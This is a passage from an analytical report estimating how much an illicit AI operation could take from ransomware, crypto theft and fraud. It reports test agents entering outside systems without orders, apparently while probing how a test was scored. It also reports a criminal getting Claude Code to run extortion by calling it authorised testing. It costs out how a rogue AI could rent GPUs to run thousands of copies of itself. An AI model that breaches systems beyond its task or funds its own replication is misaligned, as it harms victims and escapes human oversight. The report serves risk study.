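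A serious criminal would build the missing tools, so the result of zero out of 110 probably understates what a well-equipped attacker could do with the same models. Those models also date from February 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. The scores on the 2026 benchmarks show that AI got better at exploiting flaws between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither benchmark reports how much simulated money was stolen, so it is unclear from them whether the dollar trend of 2025 continued.

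## AI in real crime up to late 2026

Criminals have used AI to write scam messages, break into companies, set ransom demands and hold jobs under false names. Most of the evidence comes from firms that trace cryptocurrency and from AI developers. The tracing firms see payments but seldom how the criminals worked, while the developers see what criminals asked an AI system to do but seldom how much victims paid.

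### Scams with links to AI vendors

Scammers received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis's chapter on scams, which Asia Times republished. Some of them buy face-swapping software, deepfake tools or access to language models from Chinese vendors, often on Telegram, and pay in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis compared scam operations that had visible links to these vendors with operations that had none:

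| | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average number of transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

A few huge operations could raise an average by themselves, but the typical operation with a link also took about nine times as much per day as one without, so the gap seems to be real. This doesn't show that AI caused it, because larger and better-organised gangs may be the ones that buy AI tools.

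Chainalysis rated scams that used phishing kits (ready-made packages of fake websites and messages) as 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective. Some phishing kits probably cost less than $500. If such a small purchase could multiply anyone's income several hundredfold, every scammer would make it and the gap would close. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between gangs that buy from specialist vendors and gangs that don't. The same differences could easily explain the ratio of 4.5 for scams that used AI.

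Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which don't show up on a blockchain, so the group with no visible link to an AI vendor includes AI users too. This error runs in the other direction and would make the gap look smaller than it is. A better test would measure how the same operation changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, which the ledger dates, and compare that change with the change in similar operations that never paid one.

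Chainalysis thinks AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes them more persuasive. Its figures support the first claim better than the second. Scam operations linked to AI took in about nine times as much money as others, in about nine times as many transfers, so each transfer brought in roughly the same amount. AI may have helped scammers persuade more people to pay, but it doesn't seem to have increased how much each person paid.

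By contrast, the sector as a whole appears to have grown through fewer, larger payments. Chainalysis first put the sector's total at $9.9 billion for 2024 and $14 billion for 2025, a rise of 41%. The average payment rose from $782 to $2,764, which implies that the number of payments fell by about 60%. If customers of AI vendors had driven the growth, there would probably have been more payments of a similar size. Chainalysis may have calculated the two averages from different sets of addresses, so the figures cast doubt on that explanation but don't refute it.

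Factors other than AI explain some of the growth. Impersonation scams, in which criminals pose as an official body or company, grew by more than 1,400% in 2025. In one case, Brooklyn prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old of taking nearly $16 million by posing as customer service staff at the exchange Coinbase. His group allegedly got customers' details through bribery, and police in India arrested a former Coinbase agent accused of accepting $250,000.

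Another network sent text messages about unpaid road tolls, using a phishing kit called Lighthouse. Google alleges in a lawsuit that the network took $1 billion over three years from more than a million people in at least 121 countries. That is about $1,000 per victim and $330 million a year, more than BlackCat took in its best year. Lighthouse's sellers received only about $1.5 million from their customers. If the allegation is accurate, one criminal network could already use templates and bulk messaging to collect small sums from a very large number of people for years.

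Some accounts of Chainalysis's work credit AI with much more than the data support. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the entire $14 billion to impersonation scams that used AI. Chainalysis's total covers all cryptocurrency scams, and the largest categories were fake high-yield investments and pig butchering. The $17 billion in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* is Chainalysis's projection of what its 2025 count may become after revision. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the 4.5-fold gap as the same operation reaching and defrauding more people, although Chainalysis compared different operations.

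### Extortion with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented extortion case. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen files. It then analysed victims' finances to choose ransom amounts and wrote notes threatening to publish the data.

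The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. Anthropic gave no figure for payments, but a rough estimate is possible by assuming that all 17 organisations received a demand and that 15% paid in full. That was the payment rate in the second quarter of 2026 among Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone. Two or three victims would then have paid a total of $190,000 to $1.3 million, and a year at that pace would bring in $2.3 million to $15 million. That is a great deal for one person, but less than the roughly $40 million a year that Akira averaged in FinCEN's data.

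A second case in the same report is a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. Cheap ransomware lets more people attempt extortion, but it doesn't help them get victims to pay, which was already the step that limited the sector's income.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single provider. In a third theft, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including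 millions of payment card records, which they put on a public website to press the company to pay.

The number of organisations affected by a theft is a poor guide to the criminals' income. Criminals who break into a provider often demand money from the provider itself and threaten to release its customers' data along with its own, so a theft that affects 200 organisations may produce one ransom or none. One attacker also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the extorted companies as legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws, so even small lawful payments seem to have been worth collecting.

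AI saved these criminals time. One of them used a single stolen developer's credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also cut their costs by stealing victims' keys to AI services. They used one such key for about three weeks to attack other targets, while the victim paid for the computing power.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and describes them as untypical. They also provide little evidence about the strongest models, since the only case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models concerned copying a model's abilities, not theft. A broader Anthropic study examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to create malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence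 rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic included only accounts for which it had enough detail, so that share may not hold for all the accounts it banned. The study did not measure how much criminals earned from using AI.

Developers also see only their own customers. Criminals use Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and models that their makers sell without safeguards, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation. Its main example from ransomware is FunkSec, a group with little apparent technical skill that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang in 2024, measured by number of attacks rather than income. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code.

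The same organisation's account of the Claude extortion case seems to mix in details from a separate campaign. It dates the attack on 17 companies to September 2025 and describes it as almost autonomous, but Anthropic had already published the case in August. The description better fits a campaign that Anthropic reported in November and attributed to a suspected state-backed group.

Ransomware's total income stayed flat in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by half, as one would expect if AI mainly helped criminals break in. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the 2026 cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The ransom calculations in the 2025 case may matter more because they could affect how much a victim pays. But gangs already based their demands on victims' size before AI could do it for them.

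### North Korean workers in foreign jobs

North Korea also earns money by placing computer specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic's 2025 report described workers who used Claude to invent career histories, prepare for interviews and then do the job. About 80% of their activity was consistent with current employment. By type of task, 61% was work on websites and other user interfaces, 26% was general programming and 10% was interview preparation.

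Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI. Training such specialists took years, which had limited how many North Korea could send. If AI can replace much of that training, the country can fill many more jobs. However, the evidence is biased toward workers who need the most help, because Anthropic sees only those who use Claude, and skilled workers who rarely ask for help would barely appear in its data.

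Anthropic reports an FBI estimate that the workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. At an assumed salary of $100,000, earning $300 million would require 3,000 jobs. Anthropic believes each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once, but doesn't say how many. The FBI's estimate doesn't separate the income that AI made possible from what the workers would have earned anyway.

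This income is also awkward to count as gross takings. The employer pays a salary and is deceived about who receives it, but it gets work it finds acceptable, so it loses less than it would in a theft of the same sum. Satisfied employers also have less reason to look for fraud, which may help the income last. Even so, it is well below the $2 billion that North Korea's hackers stole in 2025.

### Agents that acted without orders

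In all of the crimes described so far, AI worked for people who planned the crime and stood to collect the money, rather than stealing for itself. This was true even where AI agents did most of the work, since Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

In 2026 AI agents from more than one developer also entered outside systems without being told to. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Neither incident is a documented case of an AI system stealing money for itself.

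The incidents still matter to the ceiling argument because breaking in is the first step of many thefts. To steal money, an agent that got into a company by accident would also have to reach a system that can transfer it and have some use for the proceeds. An agent trying to score well on a test has an obvious reason to look for the scoring system, but seldom a reason to look for a bank account.

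### Why loss data can't settle the matter

If AI had raised criminal income by a fifth, the published totals probably wouldn't show it. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the errors in estimates of cybercrime losses are too large to reveal a moderate rise caused by AI. Even a rise of about 20%, which would reach the $100 billion threshold some companies use, is small next to the uncertainty in the researchers' own estimate. At least one AI company and a Californian law, SB 53, use a far lower threshold of $1 billion, which would be a rise of only 0.2%.

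Chainalysis's scam total for a given year grows by an average of 24% between one report and the next, so ordinary revisions are larger than the effect that Lukosiute and colleagues are looking for. Comparing only first counts removes some of the error, but only if Chainalysis misses about the same share of scams each year.

Better totals would still not show what criminals would have earned without AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, but they might have risen by 10% or 30% without language models. Defenders also use AI, so the total reflects its net effect. Flat ransomware income could mean that AI has done little for attackers, or that it has helped attackers and defenders about equally.

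Lukosiute and colleagues add that defenders won't benefit equally. Large companies and rich countries spend the most on security, while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may fall behind. Total losses could then stay flat while more of them fall on the victims who can least afford them.

They propose to watch for more direct signs of AI's influence:

- AI-generated code in samples of malware
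- discussions on criminal forums about which AI tools work
- changes in the number and kind of workers that fraud operations employ
- regular tests of AI systems on the steps of typical attacks

Researchers would choose a set of crimes that represents the main kinds of cybercrime, weighted by how much damage each does, and then pick measurable signs for each crime. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would periodically review the evidence and estimate whether AI had increased the damage from a type of crime by more than a set amount, such as 20%.

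Some of these signs are already visible, but they mostly show that criminals are using AI. FunkSec's code was an example of the first sign, but it came with no evidence of higher income, and neither did TRM's inference that North Korea's hackers used AI against Binance. Forum posts are even weaker evidence, since people who sell criminal tools have an incentive to praise them.

Changes in fraud operations' workforces are probably the most informative sign of whether AI is affecting their income. In the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues described, most staff did the early messaging that AI can increasingly handle. If scam compounds cut those jobs while their traced income held steady or grew, AI would be the likely reason. A fall in the prices that gangs pay each other for workers would also suggest that AI was replacing them. Police raids also affect these figures, so researchers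 would need to compare raided compounds with others.

A panel could weigh such evidence better than any single figure can, but its estimate would still depend on judgement.

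## How much an illicit AI operation could take

In the best years on record, one ransomware gang took a little under $200 million, one fraud company up to $1.8 billion, and North Korea's hackers $7.4 billion. A different factor limits income from each crime, so cheap automated labour would not raise all three incomes equally.

| Crime | Largest enterprise takings in a year | Sector total in a year | What limits income most | Does automation loosen it? |
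|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | just under $200 million (BlackCat) | $1.25 billion (2023, the record) | Victims who refuse to pay | Little, because break-ins were already cheap |
| Cryptocurrency theft | $7.4 billion (North Korea, 2026) | about $8.3 billion (2026, calculated) | How much money a few compromised employees can move | In part: attempts get cheaper and faster, but no more money comes within reach |
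| Online fraud | $0.9–1.8 billion (Qian Zhimin's company) | $100–500 billion | Workers' time, then accounts that can receive the money | A great deal for workers' time, hardly at all for accounts |

The total for cryptocurrency theft is North Korea's $7.4 billion divided by its share of the year's losses, which Chainalysis puts at nearly 89%, according to The Korea Times. This estimate is rough because the $7.4 billion comes from a different firm, TRM Labs. In fraud, the Prince Group may have taken more in a year than Qian's company did, but nobody has published a yearly figure for the group.

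An illicit AI operation would have by far the most room to grow in fraud. If it displaced every rival there, it would take at least 50 times as much as the largest enterprise with a known yearly income. If it did the same in ransomware, it would take about six times as much as BlackCat did. In cryptocurrency theft, it would take only slightly more than North Korea, which already takes nearly all the money stolen.

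### Four illustrations

The illustrations are worked examples, not forecasts, and each gives an AI operation the income of a human enterprise or a share of a human sector's income.

| Illustration | Gross takings in a year | Left after freezes | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang like BlackCat | about $200 million | about the same | The size of the average ransom |
| North Korea in 2025 | $2.0 billion | just under $2.0 billion | That the Bybit theft succeeds |
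| North Korea in 2026 | $7.4 billion | about $4.6 billion | That the Binance theft succeeds |
| A tenth of scam-compound income | $3.5–11 billion | unknown | Income per worker |

**A gang like BlackCat.** By FinCEN's figures, BlackCat averaged about $1.1 million per incident, compared with about $320,000 for Akira. At Akira's average, BlackCat's number of incidents would bring in less than $60 million a year. To take $1 billion at BlackCat's average, an AI operation would need about 890 paying victims. If 28% of victims paid, it would have to attack about 3,200 organisations, or 40% of all the victims that gangs claimed in 2025. At Akira's average, it would have to attack about 11,000, more than all gangs claimed that year. An AI operation that did the affiliates' work itself would at least keep their share of the ransom.

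The Bybit hack accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.0 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea stole in 2025. It was the largest hack of the year, and NDTV Profit's *North Korea Sets Record With $2 Billion Crypto Theft In 2025* reports Chainalysis's finding that the largest hack was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one. The median hack therefore took less than about $1.5 million, and an AI operation that managed only thefts of that size would need more than 1,300 of them to match North Korea's total.

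**North Korea in 2026.** Without the Binance theft, gross takings would have been about $1 billion. The $4.6 billion total after freezes is the most that North Korea could hope to keep. Subtracting the freezes from the Binance theft leaves about $3.6 billion, but on 30 October TRM found about $2.4 billion in the thieves' hands that no issuer could freeze, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. If the thieves had only that $2.4 billion, the year's total after freezes would be about $3.4 billion.

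An AI operation would benefit from exchanging stolen stablecoins faster, before issuers freeze them. The Binance thieves exchanged $786 million before issuers stopped them, by selling stablecoins and by borrowing ether against them on Aave, a blockchain-based lending service. If they had exchanged twice as much at the same 12% cost, they would have kept roughly another $690 million. That is a modest gain on a $6.4 billion theft, and issuers could also use software to freeze tokens faster.

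**A tenth of scam-compound income.** The $3.5–11 billion is a tenth of the range that Lukosiute and colleagues find most plausible for what scam workers take in worldwide. A tenth of the UN's estimate for the compounds is $2.7–3.7 billion. The share is arbitrary, but it helps to show the scale of the work, since a tenth of it now takes 37,000 to 50,000 people.

The operation would need between 54,000 and 170,000 victims if each lost $65,000, the average for FBI complaints that involve a loss. At $970 each, the average in the American survey, it would need between 3.6 million and 11 million. It would also need bank accounts to receive the money. About 46% of the losses that Americans report to the FBI don't involve cryptocurrency, and the same share of $3.5 billion would be $1.6 billion. If a mule's account could take $10,000 before the bank closed it, the operation would use up 160,000 accounts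 a year. AI can hold the conversations, but finding that many people willing to lend their accounts would be much harder.

### The case that the ceiling roughly holds

More attempts have often failed to bring in more money. Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 but made the same income. In the first half of 2026, cryptocurrency thieves carried out a record number of hacks but took less than $1 billion, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. North Korea took about $643 million of that, down from about $1.7 billion a year earlier. If a shortage of labour were limiting income, income should have risen with the number of attacks.

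Large thefts also leave less money for the next thief to steal. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that North Korea's two thefts of April 2026 caused investors to flee one platform and another platform to fail. Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половину активів, викрадених під час хакерської атаки на Binance, вдалося заморозити* reports that Binance's customers withdrew about $5 billion after the October theft. Enforcement also seems to increase with the amount stolen, since companies froze a much larger share of the Binance money than of the Bybit money.

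The figures for early 2026 were a poor guide to the rest of the year. TRM said losses fell because there had been no theft as large as those of 2025, and warned that the overall risk had not fallen. Then the Binance thieves took more than six times as much in one night as all cryptocurrency hackers had taken in the first half of the year.

An AI operation could also choose which crimes to commit. Victims' refusal to pay limits extortion but does not stop romance scams. Limits on ransomware and theft therefore don't establish a general ceiling unless fraud is limited too, and the evidence for that is weaker. The need for bank accounts is the most plausible limit on fraud, but fraudsters' income has kept growing despite it.

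### The case that it will break

TraderTraitor may have only a dozen members, yet investigators link it to about $8.5 billion in thefts over two and a half years. If so few people can steal so much, the thefts were limited by skill, and software that supplied that skill could multiply them. Park Seong-su of the security firm Zscaler says in The Straits Times that AI tools have already made such skills easier to acquire and the operations much faster. Fraud was limited by labour too. Most of the staff in the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues studied only sent messages. Past records also give little reason to expect the current one to last.

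An AI operation with ten teams as good as TraderTraitor would take less than ten times as much. Excluding the Binance theft, TraderTraitor took about $0.9 billion a year. Ten times that is about $9 billion, more than all cryptocurrency thieves took in 2026, even with Binance included. A theft ten times the size of the one at Binance would be $64 billion, or 39% of the largest exchange's reported holdings.

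Smaller thefts offer plenty of work for cheap labour but not much money. In 2025 thieves broke into individuals' cryptocurrency wallets 158,000 times and took $713 million from 80,000 victims, according to NDTV Profit. The number of break-ins rose sharply, but the total stolen fell from 2024. An AI operation that took all of it would have made about a ninth of the Binance haul.

An illicit AI operation could most plausibly far exceed any single criminal enterprise through fraud. The illustrative $3.5–11 billion is two to twelve times what Qian's company took in a year, and it requires only a tenth of the existing fraud business. That amount would also exceed North Korea's 2025 record and, at the high end, its 2026 record.

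The answer therefore depends on how loosely one reads the ceiling. A new record within the next few years seems likely, with or without much help from AI. An income ten times the 2026 record, or $74 billion a year, seems unlikely, because an AI operation would need nearly twelve thefts the size of Binance's or most of the income of the world's scam workers. A ceiling that high still helps rule out the largest scenarios.

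### What a few billion dollars buys

Some people think the exact ceiling hardly matters, either because a few billion dollars is already enough to do serious harm or because it is far too little to matter next to what AI companies spend. Both claims can be tested against the price of computing power, which is what an AI system trying to copy or improve itself would most need to buy.

AI systems run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), most made by Nvidia. The H100 is an older model and the B200 a newer one. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives market rents for August 2026 from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists what Nebius, which rents out computing power, has charged since 1 October.

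| Chip and source of price | Rent per hour | Chips that $1 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, market rate in August | about $3 | about 38,000 |
| H100, Nebius | $4.50 | about 25,000 |
| H200, Nebius | $5.40 | about 21,000 |
| B200, market rate in August | $5.50–5.80 | about 20,000 |
| B200, Nebius | $8.50 | about 13,000 |
| B300, Nebius | $9.50 | about 12,000 |

GPU rents rose quickly in 2026, so stolen money lost buying power while the thief waited to launder it. At January's market rate of just under $2 an hour, $1 billion would have rented more than 57,000 H100s for a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a similar trend using data from Ornn Data, but reports of it differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents rose by 160% over the year, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports a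 143% rise.

Buying chips costs more upfront than renting them. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a Chinese seller's quote of 3.4 million yuan, or about $500,000, for one H100 machine. Such machines normally hold eight chips, so $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips. The quoted price equals 40 months of rent at the highest rate in the Yangtze River Delta. SMM warns against treating this single quote as the market price. An owner also needs a building and a large supply of electricity, which makes the machines easier for police to find.

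Renting that much in secret would also be difficult. A customer spending $1 billion a year with Nebius would provide about 30% of the $3.0–3.4 billion in revenue the company expects for 2026, and Nebius would find out who a customer of that size was before accepting it, as any company would. The AI operation could instead spread its spending over 1,000 accounts of $1 million each at many companies, but it would need 1,000 believable customers.

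If it managed this, $1 billion would run about 3,200 to 4,800 copies of an AI system for a year, assuming each copy needed its own machine with eight H100s. One machine can usually serve many requests at once, so the number of copies could be much higher. METR was concerned about AI agents that multiply into the thousands or millions, and $1 billion would be enough for at least the lower end of that range.

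A few billion dollars can also pay for a small state's weapons. North Korea's hackers may fund nearly half of its banned weapons programmes, according to The Straits Times. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told The Korea Times that this much money, along with closer ties to Russia and China, gives the country's leader less reason to compromise over nuclear arms.

These sums are small beside the AI industry's revenue and spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 billion in less than six days, and the equivalent of North Korea's $4.6 billion in 26 days. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and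 Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is $1 billion every 12 hours. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs and expand its data centres, Asianet Newsable reports. That loan is more than five times what North Korea stole in 2026.

An illicit AI operation that stole about as much as the largest criminal enterprises have couldn't fund a rival to the leading AI companies, but it could pay for thousands of copies of an existing system. Both conclusions hold whether the ceiling is $2 billion or $7 billion.

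The height of the ceiling does matter for aims in between. At $11 billion a year, the top of the fraud illustration, an AI operation could rent between 280,000 and 420,000 H100s at the rates above, if demand on that scale didn't push rents up further. That income would be about a sixth of Anthropic's annualised revenue, enough to pay for serious research as well as copies of the AI. Whether the operation took in a tenth of scam-compound income or a hundredth could therefore determine what it was able to do.

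The comparison also supports Karnofsky's view that lawful work pays better. Anthropic's annualised revenue, much of it from selling the work of AI systems, is nearly nine times what North Korea stole in its record year. An AI system working for itself would need a legal identity, or a person willing to lend one, before customers could pay it on the same terms.

### The largest drug traffickers

Drug trafficking is the usual example of large-scale crime, although its income is no easier to measure than that of fraud. In *Cocaine Incorporated*, published in The New York Times Magazine, Patrick Radden Keefe (2012) estimated that Mexico's Sinaloa cartel had an income of about $3 billion a year. He started from a RAND estimate that all Mexican cartels together earned $6.6 billion from exporting drugs to the United States, and gave Sinaloa 40% to 60% of that market. The US Justice Department's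 estimate for Mexican and Colombian groups together was much higher, at $18 billion to $39 billion. The same market shares would give Sinaloa $7 billion to $23 billion, which is probably too much because the Justice Department's range includes the Colombian groups.

Court records imply a lower figure, about $0.5 billion a year. In 2019 an American judge ordered the cartel's former leader, Joaquín Guzmán, to forfeit $12.6 billion. Prosecutors had calculated that sum by multiplying the quantity of drugs they could tie to him over about 25 years by the drugs' price, so it leaves out shipments they couldn't prove.

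Estimates for the Italian mafia differ even more. The research institute Demoskopika put the 2013 revenue of the 'Ndrangheta, a Calabrian mafia that trades heavily in cocaine, at €53 billion. Transcrime, a research centre in Milan, had estimated about €3.5 billion.

If the lower estimates are closer to the truth, the largest trafficking organisations take a few billion dollars a year. North Korea's hackers took more than that in 2026 with far fewer people. Traffickers' income is steadier, however, because their customers keep buying, while an exchange that has lost $6 billion will try hard to prevent another theft.

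An AI operation couldn't easily copy drug trafficking. Traffickers have to grow or make a physical product and move it across borders, and much of the final price pays people for risking prison or death. Cartels also depend on violence and bribery to hold territory and enforce debts. An AI operation could plan routes, take orders and arrange laundering, but it would have to hire growers, couriers and gunmen. They would want most of the money and could inform on the operation, so it would lose the advantage of having few human staff. Suppliers who give credit because they can threaten a debtor's family might also require an AI system to pay in advance.

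An AI operation is more likely to make money from drugs by selling services to traffickers, for example by moving their cryptocurrency. Its income would then be a fee on their revenue.

### Defenders' AI and damage without takings

Defenders have more money than thieves. Lukosiute and colleagues cite three market estimates of worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024, from $155 billion to $244 billion, and use a midpoint of about $200 billion. That is 27 times what North Korea stole in 2026. Spending on this scale also gives security companies a strong reason to build AI into their products. But the money is spread across millions of organisations, and a thief needs only one gap. A large exchange can afford AI that monitors every withdrawal and every employee's computer. A retired person talking to a scammer has much less protection, which is another reason to expect AI to raise income from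 fraud more than from heists.

Takings are also a poor measure of the harm that AI could do. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy or encrypt data. It estimates that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry demanded ransoms, but its bitcoin addresses collected only around $140,000, or roughly one dollar for every $7,000 of damage.

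Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry's code contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

Halstead and Righetti identify one main obstacle to such attacks, which is the need for what they call elite exploits. These are ways into widely used software that require no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control of the machine. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, developed the ones used in both worms. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and attackers used them within two months. Lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers before software became more secure, so Halstead and Righetti expect many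 people would try again if AI supplied the missing skill.

To estimate how much AI could increase the damage from computer worms, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents imagined that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, using freely downloadable models without safeguards. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, expected damage from the first such worm rose by about $1–10 billion a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

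In the survey, the median expert expected AI to provide this much help in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They didn't think the threshold had been met when they wrote, because nobody had released a model that strong without safeguards.

Survey respondents also considered giving trusted defenders a four-month head start with a new model before its public release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but opinions differed widely on how much. Several doubted four months would be long enough to repair the software that everyone depends on.
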